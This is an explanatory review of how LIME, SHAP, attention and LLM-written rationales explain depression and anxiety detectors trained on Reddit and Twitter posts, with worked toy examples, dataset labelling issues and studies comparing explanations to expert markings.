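# Explaining Models That Detect Depression and Anxiety from Social Media Posts: LIME, SHAP, Attention and LLM-Written Rationales

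## Depression and anxiety detectors, and what explaining them means

A depression or anxiety detector is a model that uses social media text to classify a post, or the person who wrote it, as showing signs of the disorder or not. Researchers have been building such models for over a decade, hoping to identify people who need help before they go to a clinic. Depression here means major depressive disorder, a low mood or loss of interest that lasts at least two weeks and usually disturbs sleep, appetite, energy or concentration. Anxiety covers several disorders. The typical one is generalised anxiety disorder, in which a person has worry that is hard to control on most days over a long period, with physical signs such as restlessness, tense muscles or poor sleep.

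Most detectors return only a label or a score. Explanation methods try to give the reason for that output. Two of the best known, LIME and SHAP, remove words from a post and measure how the output changes. Other methods read the attention weights inside a neural network (the shares that words or posts receive when the network averages its inputs) or have a large language model (LLM) write a reason in sentences. *Explainable AI for Mental Disorder Detection on Social Media* (Ibrahimov, Anwar and Yuan, 2024) surveys the full range of these methods. *AI in the Wild* (Tang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) pooled 67 studies of depression detection published between 2022 and 2025 and found only three that used an explanation method.

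### Posts and proxy labels

A detector learns from labelled examples. Ideally, the labels would be clinicians' diagnoses, but few datasets have them. In the studies that Tang and colleagues pooled, 76.5% of the labels came from human annotation (mostly tagging by mood or by forum), 10.3% from screening questionnaires, 7.4% from clinical assessments or medical records, and 5.9% from people's own statements about a diagnosis. So researchers mostly work with proxy labels, which stand in for a diagnosis they cannot see. The posts also come from a narrow range of platforms, with 52.2% of the studies using Twitter (now X) and 29.9% using Reddit.

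The easiest proxy to collect is the forum where a post appeared. Reddit consists of topical forums called subreddits, so a researcher can collect everything from r/Anxiety and label it "anxiety". The SWMH corpus, which contains 54,412 posts from five subreddits, has labels of this kind. Huynh and Pham (2026), in *Anxiety Detection on Social Media*, used it to compare anxiety detectors and found the word "anxiety" or a close variant in 69.3% of the posts labeled "anxiety".

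Labels from self-reported diagnoses take more work. Yates, Cohan and Goharian (2017), in *Depression and Self-Harm Risk Assessment in Online Forums*, searched Reddit for phrases like "I was just diagnosed with depression". They dropped anyone with fewer than 100 earlier posts, and three lay annotators then read each match to exclude hypotheticals, negations and quotations of other people. They kept a user if at least two of the three agreed. For each diagnosed user, they picked twelve controls who wrote in similar subreddits about as often and had never posted in a mental-health forum or used a term related to depression or mental health. They also deleted the diagnosed users' posts that were in mental-health forums or contained depression terms, because a detector could otherwise have distinguished the groups by vocabulary alone. The final dataset had 9,210 diagnosed users and 107,274 controls.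 Yates and colleagues concede that nobody can verify the self-reports.

*SMHD* (Cohan, Soldaini and colleagues, 2018) extended the method to nine conditions. It counts a user as diagnosed when a diagnosis phrase and the name of a condition appear within 40 characters of each other. A manual check of 900 matches, 100 per condition, found an average precision of 95.8%, with anxiety lowest at 90%. Most errors came from sentences that name a second condition alongside the diagnosed one, such as when a user reports a diagnosis of depression and adds that anxiety is a problem too. Of the diagnosed users, 26.7% reported more than one condition.

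Dataset builders disagree about which posts to delete afterwards. Cohan and colleagues removed all mental-health posts from both diagnosed users and controls. *Symptom Identification for Interpretable Detection of Multiple Mental Disorders* (2022) describes a dataset built the same way, except that it drops only the diagnosis posts, because its detector has to find symptoms and people describe those in the posts that Cohan and colleagues removed. *A Psychologically Informed Part-of-Speech Analysis of Depression in Social Media* (2021) examines the eRisk 2018 depression data, whose organisers removed mentions of the diagnosis but allowed controls who were active in the depression subreddit.

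These decisions determine which cues a detector can learn, and therefore what an explanation of it can reveal. Ibrahimov and colleagues call the post used to label a user, such as "I have been diagnosed with depression", an "anchor post". If anchor posts stay in the training data, a detector can score well by finding the word "diagnosed".

### From text to a score

The oldest kind of detector counts words. It turns a post into a list of numbers, one per word in the vocabulary, usually with TF-IDF weighting, which raises words that are frequent in this post and rare elsewhere. A linear model then computes

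score = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

where xᵢ is the number for word i, wᵢ is a weight learned in training and b is a constant. A support vector machine (SVM) with a linear boundary has the same form; its training picks the weights that separate the two classes by the widest margin. Word order plays no part unless the developer adds pairs of neighbouring words as features of their own. Traditional models of this sort, along with methods such as decision-tree ensembles, still made up 63.1% of the systems that Tang and colleagues counted.

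A recurrent network processes words in order and updates an internal list of numbers, the hidden state, at each word. Many depression detectors add an attention layer, which gives each word's hidden state a weight. The weights sum to one, and the weighted average of the hidden states goes to the final classifier. The model can repeat this step over posts, so that a user's history becomes a weighted average of posts.

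Each layer of a BERT-type model recomputes the numbers representing each word from all the other words in the passage, rather than processing the words strictly from left to right. "Sleep" can therefore have a different representation after "cannot" than after "good". The model's makers first train it on large amounts of unlabelled text. A developer then adds a small classification layer and continues training on labelled posts, a step called fine-tuning. MentalBERT is a version whose first stage of training used Reddit posts about mental health.

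An LLM needs no classification layer because it can generate the class name as text. Developers either fine-tune one on labelled posts or prompt it with an instruction and the post ("zero-shot"). However, the generated text may not match any label.

Huynh and Pham ran these kinds of detector, except the recurrent network, on the same SWMH posts, with four possible labels: anxiety, depression, bipolar disorder and suicidal ideation. The scores below are F1 scores for the anxiety class. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged posts that carried the label) and recall (the share of labelled posts that the model flagged).

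| Detector | How the researchers set it up | F1, anxiety |
|---|---|---|
| SVM on TF-IDF | trained on 29,558 posts | 0.781 |
| BERT-base | fine-tuned on the same posts | 0.824 |
| MentalBERT | fine-tuned on the same posts | 0.831 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, a small LLM | fine-tuned on 9,997 posts | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | prompted, no training | 0.806 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | prompted, no training | 0.846 |

Only 6.5 points separate the word counter from the best LLM, though the comparison is slightly inexact because the scores for the two prompted models come from a 5,000-post sample of the test set. GPT-5.6 Luna also failed to return a valid label for 15.1% of posts. *Interpretable Depression Detection from Social Media Text Using LLM-Derived Embeddings* (Kim, Imieye and Yin, 2025) found that prompted LLMs did well on yes-or-no depression detection but struggled to grade severity.

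Simple models sometimes outperform deeper ones. *MindSET* (Mankarious, Zirikly and colleagues, 2025) introduced a newer Reddit dataset of self-reported diagnoses, on which an SVM using word counts reached an F1 of 0.86 for depression and 0.87 for anxiety. A fine-tuned RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, reached 0.83 for both. Part of the gap may be due to input length, because the SVM used all of a user's pooled posts, while the fine-tuned models could take only 256 tokens (words or pieces of words), a small part of a typical history. Across the literature, deeper models are more accurate, by about five points in the meta-analysis by Tang and colleagues after adjustment for task and data. Still, a developer should check that an opaque model performs better before choosing it over a readable one.

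### One post or a whole history

A post-level detector labels a single post, while a user-level detector labels a person from many posts. In Yates and colleagues' dataset, the average user had written 969 posts. Their model runs the same small network over each post, merges the results into one representation of the user, and classifies that representation.

In the meta-analysis, 79.1% of the studies classify posts and 22.4% classify users (a few do both). Tang and colleagues report an average correlation between prediction and label of 0.75 for yes-or-no post detectors, 0.53 for yes-or-no user detectors and 0.25 for user-level severity. In the MindSET experiments, however, user-level detection scored higher. Fine-tuning on whole users gave an F1 of 0.83 for both depression and anxiety, while fine-tuning on single posts, with a slightly different base model, gave 0.78 and 0.79. The difference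 probably comes from the source of the labels. Annotators who label a post judge the same words that the model sees, whereas a label based on a self-reported diagnosis describes the person and is applied even to their posts about unrelated topics, such as a football match.

To explain a prediction about a single post, it can be enough to show which words influenced it, but explaining a prediction about a user requires first identifying which of several hundred posts mattered. A clinician would care about the user, because one post cannot capture a disorder that lasts weeks.

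### What the questionnaires measure

Two short questionnaires are the clinical standard for this field. The PHQ-9 screens for depression with nine items that match the nine criteria for a major depressive episode in the DSM-5, the American diagnostic manual. Respondents rate how often each symptom bothered them over the past two weeks, from 0 ("not at all") to 3 ("nearly every day"), for a total of 0 to 27. Scores of 5, 10, 15 and 20 are the cutoffs for mild, moderate, moderately severe and severe symptoms. *Clinical association between current depressive symptoms and odds ratio product*, a study of patients at US sleep centres, cites a pooled analysis of about 44,500 people that compared the PHQ-9 with semi-structured psychiatric interviews. In that analysis, 88% of people in a depressive episode scored 10 or more, and 86% of those not in one scored below 10.

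The GAD-7 does the same for generalised anxiety, with seven items and a range of 0 to 21. *Diagnostic Validity of the Generalized Anxiety Disorder-7 (GAD-7) among Pregnant Women* lists the items, which cover feeling nervous, being unable to stop worrying, worrying about too many things, trouble relaxing, restlessness, irritability and fear that something awful might happen. *Sex-based disparities in the association between uric acid levels and anxiety* reports that a score of 10 or more had a sensitivity of 89% and a specificity of 82% in the original validation. In the study of pregnant women, the best cut-off was 7, with a noticeably lower sensitivity of 73% and specificity of 67%.

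Although poor sleep is common in both depression and anxiety, the PHQ-9 depression questionnaire has an item on sleep and the GAD-7 anxiety questionnaire does not. A highlighted "cannot sleep" therefore matches a questionnaire item in a depression detector but not in an anxiety detector.

There is also more evidence on depression than on anxiety. Cohan and colleagues found 14,139 users who reported a depression diagnosis and 8,783 who reported an anxiety diagnosis; Mankarious and colleagues found 6,530 and 3,772. Of the eleven detector studies that Ibrahimov and colleagues list as focused on explainability, eight concern depression, two suicidal ideation and one anorexia. None is about anxiety alone, though the survey also describes a study by Kerz and colleagues that applied LIME and SHAP to five conditions, including anxiety. Work on suicide risk often stands in for missing work on depression.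 Suicidal ideation is related to depression, but it is a warning sign that can accompany several disorders, and a method that picks out sensible words in posts about suicide may do worse on posts about worry, where the language is vaguer.

### Who asks for an explanation

The developer of a detector wants to know whether it responds to symptoms or to a shortcut, a cue that predicts the label in this dataset without being a sign of the disorder. That question is mostly about thousands of predictions, so it calls for a *global* explanation, which describes what the model relies on across a dataset.

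A clinician with one patient and little time needs a *local* explanation, meaning an explanation of a single prediction. The clinician needs to know what in the patient's writing raised the score and whether it corresponds to anything they could ask about in an interview. Kandala, Moharir and Nayak (2025), in *From Explainability to Action*, point out that giving a psychiatrist a SHAP plot in a 15-minute consultation just gives them more data to interpret. They want short summaries for clinicians, plain and humane language for patients, and audit trails for administrators.

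The person the detector flagged also has a local question, but a different one. They want to know why they were flagged, and soon also whether the result is wrong and how they could show it. Someone who wrote about a sister's diagnosis needs to learn that the word "diagnosed" raised the score. A paragraph on the symptoms of depression would not help them.

Some models can be read directly. In the linear formula above, wᵢxᵢ is exactly what word i added to the score, and a small decision tree is a list of questions that anyone can follow. For models that weren't built to be readable, developers produce *post-hoc* explanations after training, using methods such as LIME and SHAP. Attention falls between the two, because the weights are part of the computation but much else happens before and after them. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, use attention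 as an example to warn that "inherently interpretable" is a claim that needs the same tests as a post-hoc method.

### A post with three removable words

A small invented case makes it possible to compare the methods on equal terms. The post is:

"I was diagnosed last year and I cannot sleep."

Suppose that only three words can be removed from the post: "diagnosed" (D), "cannot" (C) and "sleep" (S). A toy depression detector gives each version a score between 0 and 1.

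| Removable words left in the post | Score for depression |
|---|---|
| none | 0.10 |
| D | 0.60 |
| C | 0.10 |
| S | 0.10 |
| D and C | 0.60 |
| D and S | 0.60 |
| C and S | 0.40 |
| D, C and S | 0.80 |

The eight scores, one for each version of the post, describe the toy detector completely, which is never possible for a real one. The word "diagnosed" alone raises the score from 0.10 to 0.60, enough to flag the post at a cut-off of 0.50. "Cannot" and "sleep" have no effect individually, but together they raise the score to 0.40, so the detector responds to them only as a pair. The pair adds less when "diagnosed" is present (0.20, from 0.60 to 0.80) than when it is absent (0.30).

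Even here, the question "how much did 'sleep' matter?" has more than one valid answer. Adding "sleep" to the post with none of the three words leaves the score unchanged, but deleting it from the full post lowers the score from 0.80 to 0.60.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

The 0.80 could be explained by saying "The writer reports insomnia, a recognised symptom of depression" or "The score is high mainly because the post contains the word 'diagnosed'." The second explanation describes this detector better. The first leaves out the word "diagnosed", without which "cannot sleep" gets 0.40 and no flag. Most readers would still prefer the first, because it names a real symptom and sounds like something a doctor would say.

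In the standard terms, given by Jacovi and Goldberg, *faithfulness* is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's actual reasoning process, and *plausibility* is how convincing it is to people. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) keeps both and adds *utility*, which is whether the explanation helps someone achieve their goal, such as deciding when to rely on the model. An explanation can score well on any one of these and badly on the others.

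Researchers often measure plausibility by comparing the words a method highlights with evidence spans, the passages a human expert marked as supporting the label. This comparison cannot measure faithfulness, because the expert marks what *ought* to count, and in the example would surely mark "cannot sleep" regardless of how the detector used it. Jacovi and Goldberg exclude human judgement from tests of faithfulness altogether, arguing that anyone who could judge whether an explanation matched the model would already understand the model and not need an explanation. Tests of faithfulness have to work on the model itself, for instance by deleting the supposedly important words and checking how the output changes.

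Even if an explanation helps users make better decisions, it may still be inaccurate. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the model when content words were highlighted, and their decisions would improve, even though every highlight misreported what the model had used.

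An explanation is most dangerous when it is convincing but wrong, and LLMs are very good at writing convincing explanations. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) defines a plausible explanation as one coherent with human reasoning and understanding, and cites evidence that users over-rely on LLM-written reasoning even when it is incorrect. In the example, a clinician who reads about insomnia would think the detector had noticed a symptom, when most of the score came from a diagnosis the patient already had.

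Ibrahimov and colleagues hold that an explanation in health care must be plausible, meaning that it agrees with established clinical knowledge. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) treats the pursuit of plausibility as an ethical problem, because the reader wants to understand the decision and has not asked to be persuaded. The two positions conflict less than they seem to. A clinician is right to want a detector whose reasons make clinical sense. But if a faithful explanation is implausible, the detector needs repair, and a method that makes the explanation more plausible instead hides the fault.

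Complete faithfulness is probably impossible, because any explanation shorter than the model loses something. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore ask for degrees of faithfulness instead of a yes or no. Sun notes that highlights which score words one at a time cannot capture words that act together. In the example, "cannot" and "sleep" act together, so no three fixed numbers, one for each word, can be added to the starting 0.10 to reproduce all eight scores.

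## How LIME explains a single post

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) explains one prediction by fitting a simple model, called a *surrogate*, to the detector's scores on altered copies of the post. The surrogate approximates the detector only for texts similar to this post, and its coefficients are the explanation. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed LIME to be model-agnostic, meaning that it works with any classifier. It needs only the detector's scores, so the same code runs on a word-counting SVM and on a fine-tuned BERT.

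### The algorithm

Mardaoui and Garreau (2020), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, set out what the standard software does with a text:

1. It lists the distinct words in the post. Call their number d.
2. It draws a number between 1 and d at random, picks that many words at random, and deletes every occurrence of them. It repeats this to make N altered copies (5,000 by default).
3. It runs the detector on each copy and records the score.
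4. It gives each copy a weight, which is larger the fewer words the copy has lost.
5. It fits a linear model that predicts the scores from which words are present. Copies with more weight count for more in the fit.
6. It shows the words with the largest coefficients. A positive coefficient means that the word pushed the score towards the label, a negative one that it pushed the score away.

Ribeiro and colleagues write the general problem as

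ξ(x) = the g in G that minimises L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g)

where

L(f, g, πₓ) = Σ πₓ(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

Here x is the post, f is the detector, and g is a candidate surrogate from G, the family of linear models. For each altered copy of the post, z is the text given to the detector, and z′ is a row of ones and zeros recording which words remain. The weight πₓ(z) measures how close the copy is to the original. L is the surrogate's total squared error over all the copies, weighted by πₓ(z). Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity, and ξ(x) is the surrogate LIME selects.

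For text, Ribeiro and colleagues limit each explanation to K words by making the penalty infinite for any surrogate that uses more. Because trying every set of K words would take too long, they choose the words with Lasso, a regression method that shrinks weak coefficients to zero, and then refit the weights of those words by least squares.

The weight is πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²), where D is a distance and σ, the kernel width, sets how fast the weight falls off. Mardaoui and Garreau show that for text the weight depends only on the share of words deleted, so deleting "the" lowers it as much as deleting "diagnosed". At the software's default width, the weight is about 0.98 for a copy that has lost a tenth of its words, 0.50 for one that has lost half, and 0.02 for one that has lost nine tenths.

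There is decent evidence that LIME works on simple models, though depression detectors are often much more complex. Ribeiro and colleagues trained logistic regressions and decision trees on product reviews so that each review's score depended on at most ten known words. LIME found over 90% of those words. A rival procedure that deleted one word at a time did much worse on the decision trees, because deleting a single word often doesn't change a tree's prediction. Mardaoui and Garreau later proved that, for a linear model on TF-IDF features, LIME's coefficients are roughly proportional to each word's true contribution, at least when the kernel is wide.

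### The worked example

The invented post, "I was diagnosed last year and I cannot sleep", has three removable words and so only eight versions. Sampling is unnecessary, because LIME can use all eight. The surrogate is

g = b + w₁D + w₂C + w₃S

where D, C and S are 1 if "diagnosed", "cannot" and "sleep" are present and 0 if they are not.

If all eight versions have equal weight, each word's coefficient is the average score of the four versions with the word minus the average score of the four without it. For "diagnosed" that is 0.650 − 0.175 = 0.475. For "cannot" it is 0.475 − 0.350 = 0.125, and for "sleep" it is also 0.125. The constant b is 0.05, so the surrogate predicts 0.05 + 0.475 + 0.125 + 0.125 = 0.775 for the full post, whose true score is 0.80.

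If each removed word halves a version's weight, the full post has a weight of 1, a version missing one word has ½, a version missing two has ¼, and the version missing all three has ⅛. Repeating the fit with these weights gives different coefficients. They change even more if LIME uses only the full post and the versions missing a single word.

| | Equal weights | Weight halves per removed word | At most one word removed |
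|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.050 | 0.026 | 0.000 |
| "diagnosed" | 0.475 | 0.456 | 0.400 |
| "cannot" | 0.125 | 0.156 | 0.200 |
| "sleep" | 0.125 | 0.156 | 0.200 |
| Prediction, full post (true score 0.80) | 0.775 | 0.793 | 0.800 |
| Prediction, only "diagnosed" left (true score 0.60) | 0.525 | 0.481 | 0.400 |

Every column explains the same detector's output for the same post, but "diagnosed" counts 3.8 times as much as "sleep" in the first explanation, 2.9 times in the second and twice in the third. As the weighting concentrates on near copies of the post, the surrogate fits the full post better and distant versions worse. By the last column, it predicts that a version containing only "diagnosed" would not be flagged at a cut-off of 0.50, but the detector would flag it.

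Each column is a valid description of a different neighbourhood, but nobody knows which neighbourhood to prefer. Mardaoui and Garreau see no principled way to choose the kernel width, and they show that the choice can reverse the conclusion. For one review, the word "came" had a negative coefficient at a narrow width and a positive one at the default. A developer can rerun the fit at several widths with little computation, since only the weights change and the detector doesn't need to be queried again. The main drawback is that the reader may get a range instead of a single number.

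Ribeiro and colleagues sensibly suggest reporting how well the surrogate matches the detector, but the example also shows that a good match can mislead. With equal weights, the surrogate accounts for about 94% of the variation in the eight scores, yet it gives "cannot" a fixed 0.125, even though that word affects the detector's score only when the other word of the pair is present. If K were 2, the list would contain "diagnosed" and only one word of the pair. The two words tie, so in a sampled run chance would decide which one the reader saw.

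### LIME on mental-health detectors

LIME is most useful when a prediction is wrong. In *Explainable Self-Attentive Transformer Model for Bangla Mental Health Disorder Detection*, Hridoy, Shohan and colleagues applied it to a BERT-type detector that was 97% accurate on posts in Bangla. In a post from someone who felt completely alone and always depressed, LIME assigned the most weight to the words for "alone" and "in depression". The detector also wrongly flagged a sentence telling readers they could solve their own life problems, and LIME traced the error to the word for "problems". A developer can use this to correct the detector, for instance by adding encouraging posts to the training data.

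Hameed, Nauman and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI-driven depression detection from social media using natural language processing*, ran LIME more widely. They combined four classifiers, including an SVM and a random forest, with seven ways of turning tweets into numbers, and applied LIME to all 28 combinations. They print five examples:

| Detector | Words that LIME singled out | Direction |
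|---|---|---|
| SVM on word counts | "miss", "sorry" | depression |
| XGBoost on TF-IDF | "wish", "sleep", "tooo" | depression |
| Random forest on word sequences | "work", "desk", "10am" | depression |
| Neural network on topics | "snow" | depression |
| Neural network on word vectors | "islandiva147", apparently a username | no depression |

Hameed and colleagues conclude that the words LIME highlights agree with psychological research on depressive language. The first two rows partly support this. The words in the other rows look more like ones a weak detector would rely on. The random forest gave one tweet a depression score of 0.91 even though it relied on "desk" and "10am".

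Hameed and colleagues labelled tweets by keyword, using words such as "depressed", "sad", "cry" and "alone". One tweet in the depression class comes from someone who was "a little depressed" that there were no leftovers. A detector trained on such labels learns the keyword rule, so if LIME highlights "lonely" or "sad", it has recovered that rule. The explanation would be faithful to the detector, but it would not be evidence that the detector recognises depression.

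Saxena, Garg and Ansari (2022), in *Explainable Causal Analysis of Mental Health on Social Media Data*, had better material for comparison, the dataset of 5,051 posts from *CAMS* (2022). Annotators had labelled each post with the cause of the writer's distress (bias or abuse, jobs and careers, medication, relationships, alienation, or no stated reason) and noted the text that justified the label. Saxena and colleagues trained four neural networks to predict the cause, and explained the predictions with LIME and with integrated gradients, a method that needs access to the network's internals. They then averaged the word vectors for LIME's top words and for the annotators' text, and measured the cosine similarity between the two averages, where 1 means they point in the same direction.

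LIME scored between 0.75 and 0.90, and it beat integrated gradients in all but one of 24 comparisons. But the networks were right only 45% to 51% of the time. The measure probably gives high scores to almost anything, since a network that is wrong about half the posts is unlikely to rely on nearly the same words as the annotators. LIME still scored about 0.78 on posts with no stated reason, where Saxena and colleagues describe the explanation as more or less random words. Without a baseline of words drawn at random from the same post, a similarity of 0.85 is hard to interpret.

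### LIME's words against an expert's

In *Explaining Models of Mental Health via Clinically Grounded Auxiliary Tasks*, Zirikly and Dredze (2022) compared LIME's explanations with an expert's markings, word by word. They wanted to know whether a detector that also learns to predict the nine PHQ-9 symptoms gives explanations that a clinician would find more useful. They used 7,830 tweets, 2,132 of them labeled "depressive" and marked yes or no for each symptom.

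The study's three detectors were a logistic regression on TF-IDF features, a small neural network, and a multitask version of that network trained to predict depression and its nine symptoms together. A researcher with experience in mental health and language marked the words that signalled depression in 105 depressive test tweets. A second expert with a psychology degree checked 25 of the tweets, and the two repeated the process until the second expert accepted 85% of the markings.

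For each tweet, Zirikly and Dredze took the ten words that LIME ranked highest and counted a hit if they matched all or part of a marked phrase. Matches on only function words or pronouns did not count. Zirikly and Dredze also trained separate symptom detectors to go with the logistic regression and the plain network, ran LIME on the symptom outputs of all three systems, and merged those words with the depression words into a new top ten. The tweet counts below are calculated from the recall figures, which match whole numbers of the 105 tweets.

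| Detector | F1 for depression | Recall of LIME's words | Recall with symptom words merged in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.673 | 0.61 (64 tweets) | 0.629 (66 tweets) |
| Neural network | 0.398 | 0.267 (28 tweets) | 0.276 (29 tweets) |
| Multitask network | 0.611 | 0.524 (55 tweets) | 0.533 (56 tweets) |

Zirikly and Dredze conclude that symptom models make the explanations more meaningful, but the improvement is only two tweets for the logistic regression and one for each of the networks. As a control, they replaced the nine symptom models with nine depression models trained on random samples. Merging in the words from those models lowered recall to 0.60, 0.24 and 0.51, so the gain doesn't come simply from pooling more models. Still, with only 105 tweets, the gain is far too small to settle whether symptom models improve the explanations.

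The results for the symptom words alone are less encouraging. For the logistic regression, recall was only 0.152, and most of that came from the self-harm model. For the plain neural network, recall was 0.267 for all nine symptoms, even though only one tweet in the sample mentioned a concentration problem and 46 mentioned self-harm. Identical results would be unlikely if the network had learned to recognize each symptom separately.

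The neural network's low score arose because it labelled every test tweet depressive. Its recall was therefore 1, and its precision of 0.249 matched the share of test tweets that were depressive (377 of 1,516, or 24.9%). LIME cannot find good reasons for a detector's labels if the labels weren't based on any, so the low score arguably reflects well on LIME.

The recall figures also don't show how generous the scoring is. Under partial matching, "lost hope" counts as a full hit for "lost hope in life", and a single content word can be enough. Recall doesn't penalize irrelevant words, so nine of them in a list don't lower the score, and a method that highlighted the whole tweet would score perfectly. In another respect, the scoring is too strict. In one example tweet, the writer says that existence is pointless and everything hurts, and then that they can't sleep and feel sick after eating.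 The expert marked only the first two statements, so an explanation that pointed to "can't sleep" would have received no credit, although sleep has its own item on the PHQ-9.

All of these numbers measure plausibility. Merging in the symptom words even reduces faithfulness for the logistic regression and the plain network, because those words come from separate models that did not contribute to the depression score. Zirikly and Dredze admit this and defend the merged list as a way to direct a clinician's attention to relevant words. That use is fair as long as nobody presents the list as an explanation of the detector's score. They could also have tested faithfulness directly for the logistic regression, whose weights can be inspected.

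### Explanations that change between runs

LIME samples at random, so two runs on the same post can give different explanations. Ribeiro and colleagues called the method "fairly robust to sampling noise". In *Are Your Explanations Reliable?*, Burger, Chen and Le (2023) tested this claim on three text collections. They varied only the number of samples, from 1,000 to 7,000, and compared each explanation with the one from the default 5,000. Average similarity was 82% and 84% on two collections and 71.5% on the third, a set of film reviews. Similarity was lower for longer documents.

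Removing words from a post with 30 distinct words can produce over a billion versions, of which LIME samples a few thousand. Mardaoui and Garreau proved that LIME's coefficients converge as the number of samples increases, but the number their guarantee requires grows with up to the ninth power of the number of distinct words. That is a worst-case bound, and in their experiments on reviews of about 30 distinct words, 5,000 samples gave results close to the theory. LIME is therefore more reliable for a tweet than for a long Reddit post.

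Small edits to the post can also change LIME's explanation. Burger and colleagues wrote a program that swaps unimportant words for near-synonyms to change LIME's ranking as much as possible while keeping the meaning and the predicted label. In a patient's description of symptoms, it replaced "gets" with "becomes" and "regularly" with "consistently". The predicted disease stayed the same, but the word "joint", from "joint pain", fell from third place to eleventh, so a clinician who reads only the top few words would have seen a different set of symptoms.

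Taking more samples can reduce the variation between runs, but each sample requires another call to the detector. Ribeiro and colleagues needed under three seconds for 5,000 samples with a random forest on a laptop, but around ten minutes to explain one prediction of a large image network. For a user with 969 posts, the average in the Reddit dataset of Yates and colleagues, explaining every post with the default 5,000 samples takes about 4.8 million calls. Fixing the random seed makes the output repeatable without extra calls, but it only hides the variation. Repeating the run and showing which words stay in the list is more transparent, but it multiplies the number of calls by the number of runs.

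### Copies that nobody would write

On average, LIME deletes about half the words in a post. One copy of the example might read "was last and cannot". A BERT-type detector learned from complete sentences, so its score for such a fragment may be a poor guide to how it scores real posts. Deleting words also affects detectors that only count words, because TF-IDF values are usually scaled to the length of the text. As Mardaoui and Garreau point out, removing some words therefore changes the values for all the remaining words.

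LIME handles negation worst. If it deletes "cannot" from the example, the remaining text ends "and I sleep", which reports the opposite of insomnia. The surrogate treats this as the same post with one piece of evidence missing. Zirikly and Dredze print a paraphrased tweet whose writer suspects they are "not even mentally ill" and are only seeking attention. LIME listed "mentally" and "ill" for all three detectors. A list of separate words cannot show what "not" negates, whatever number "not" receives. The expert's marking doesn't show the negation either, because it includes "mentally ill" and leaves out "not".

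One fix is to delete phrases as units. If "cannot sleep" is a single removable item, the example has four versions, and with equal weights the coefficients become 0.45 for "diagnosed" and 0.25 for "cannot sleep". These coefficients describe this detector much better, but someone has to choose the phrases beforehand. Testing every pair of words instead adds 435 terms for a post of 30 distinct words, which requires far more samples and gives the reader a longer list. Another option is to replace words with plausible alternatives from a language model instead of deleting them. The copies then read like real posts, but the explanation also depends on which words the language model inserts.

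### Detectors built to fool LIME

Unnatural copies also give a dishonest developer an opening. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, showed how to use it against LIME and against SHAP, which divides the score among the inputs by a rule from game theory. They trained an extra classifier to tell real records from altered ones, then combined it with two others:

- For a real record, the system returns the output of a biased model.
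- For an altered record, it returns the output of a harmless model.

Slack and colleagues disguised biased models so that they made biased decisions about real people but harmless ones on altered records. Because LIME works mostly from altered records, it describes the harmless decisions. They tested this on data about criminal defendants, crime in US communities and loan applicants. For the defendants, the biased model used only race. LIME correctly ranked race first when they explained that model directly, but once they disguised it, the explanations pointed to an irrelevant feature they had added for this purpose.

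Their experiments used tabular data, so the result does not automatically apply to posts. Text may well be easier to attack, because the fragments LIME creates by deleting words, such as "was last and cannot", look so little like real posts. A vendor could sell a detector that relies on the word "diagnosed" for real posts and on symptom words for these fragments, and LIME would show a hospital a list of symptoms. *SHLIME* (2025) proposes a defence against this kind of attack. A buyer can also test the detector on pairs of natural posts that are identical except for the suspect word. The detector cannot tell these posts from real ones, but someone has to suspect the word first and write the pairs.

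## How SHAP divides a prediction among words

SHAP (Shapley Additive Explanations) compares the detector's score for the full post with its score when all the removable words are missing, and divides the difference among those words. Like LIME, it removes words, but it assigns credit by a rule from game theory that Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing what a group of players earns together. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) adapted the rule to machine learning by treating the inputs as the players and the model's output as the payoff.

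### The average over all orders

Start with the version of the post that lacks all the removable words, and add them back one at a time. Each word changes the score by some amount, which depends on the words already there. Shapley's rule therefore goes through every possible order and takes each word's average. The invented post, "I was diagnosed last year and I cannot sleep", has three removable words and so six orders:

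| Order of adding | "diagnosed" adds | "cannot" adds | "sleep" adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| diagnosed, cannot, sleep | 0.50 | 0 | 0.20 |
| diagnosed, sleep, cannot | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0 |
| cannot, diagnosed, sleep | 0.50 | 0 | 0.20 |
| cannot, sleep, diagnosed | 0.40 | 0 | 0.30 |
| sleep, diagnosed, cannot | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0 |
| sleep, cannot, diagnosed | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0 |
| **Average (Shapley value)** | **0.467** | **0.117** | **0.117** |

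Before rounding, the three values sum to exactly 0.70, the difference between 0.80 for the full post and 0.10 for the post without the three words.

The general formula for word i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |T|! · (n − |T| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(T with i) − v(T) ]

where n is the number of removable words, T runs over every set of words that leaves out i, |T| is the number of words in T, and v is the score of the version containing only those words. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the words in T come before i. For "diagnosed", the fractions are ⅓ for the empty set, ⅙ each for "cannot" and "sleep" alone, and ⅓ for the pair.

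LIME's numbers do not have to add up in this way. With equal weights, its surrogate predicts 0.775 for the full post and is slightly off for the post without the three words. SHAP matches both scores exactly but is slightly less accurate than LIME on the versions in between. If "cannot" is the only one of the three words left in the post, adding up the SHAP values predicts 0.217 and LIME's surrogate predicts 0.175, while the detector's real score is 0.10. An exact sum therefore doesn't make SHAP a better description of the detector overall.

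### The properties behind the rule

Shapley's rule is the only one with all of the following properties, which Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, set out in their critique of SHAP:

- *Efficiency:* the values add up to the whole difference between the two scores. Lundberg and Lee call this local accuracy.
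- *Symmetry:* two words that always add the same amount get the same value.
- *Dummy:* a word that never changes the score gets zero.
- *Additivity:* if a detector's score is the sum of two models' scores, each word's value is the sum of its values for the two models.

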